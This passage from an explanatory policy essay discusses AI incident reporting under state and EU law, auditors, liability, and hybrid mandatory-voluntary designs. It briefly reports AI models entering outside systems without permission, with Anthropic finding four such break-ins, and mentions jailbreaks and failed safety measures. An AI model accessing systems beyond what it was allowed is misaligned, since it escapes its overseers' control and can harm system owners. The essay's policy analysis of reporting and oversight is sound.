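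Few people other than officials can check the reports, because they are exempt from public-records laws. Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028, but it is unclear how far they will examine incident reporting. The law requires them to audit compliance with its section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Auditors could probably still examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

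Some of the Forum's concerns have practical answers. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for running the system, which should help pay for staff who can act on reports. On liability, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts this will always hold in practice. The state laws contain no such assurance, and keeping a report out of public-records requests does not necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

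A legislature can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the case for this using examples from health care, transport and cybersecurity, and finds limited reporting systems inadequate. US aviation already combines the two. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses to a confidential programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds reporters' anonymity as a design choice, so a state could require reports of serious events and still accept anonymous reports of near misses.

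Arnold and Llerena would widen the duty to cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies send a brief notice while still dealing with the problem and give details later, with periodic or anonymised reports for less urgent events. They would also let regulators adjust the definition and investigate. The Forum has a point about this version, because almost every test of a new model produces something that could be called "unexpected".

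A simpler trigger would avoid much of the dispute. A state could require a short notice whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or someone steals a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Staff would not have to judge the model's intentions or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Experience in 2026 suggests that officials could handle the volume. Anthropic's wider search found only four break-ins, and OpenAI's notices by October numbered in the hundreds at most, as far as is known. The Forum's case for voluntary sharing is much stronger for jailbreaks and near misses, which are far more numerous.
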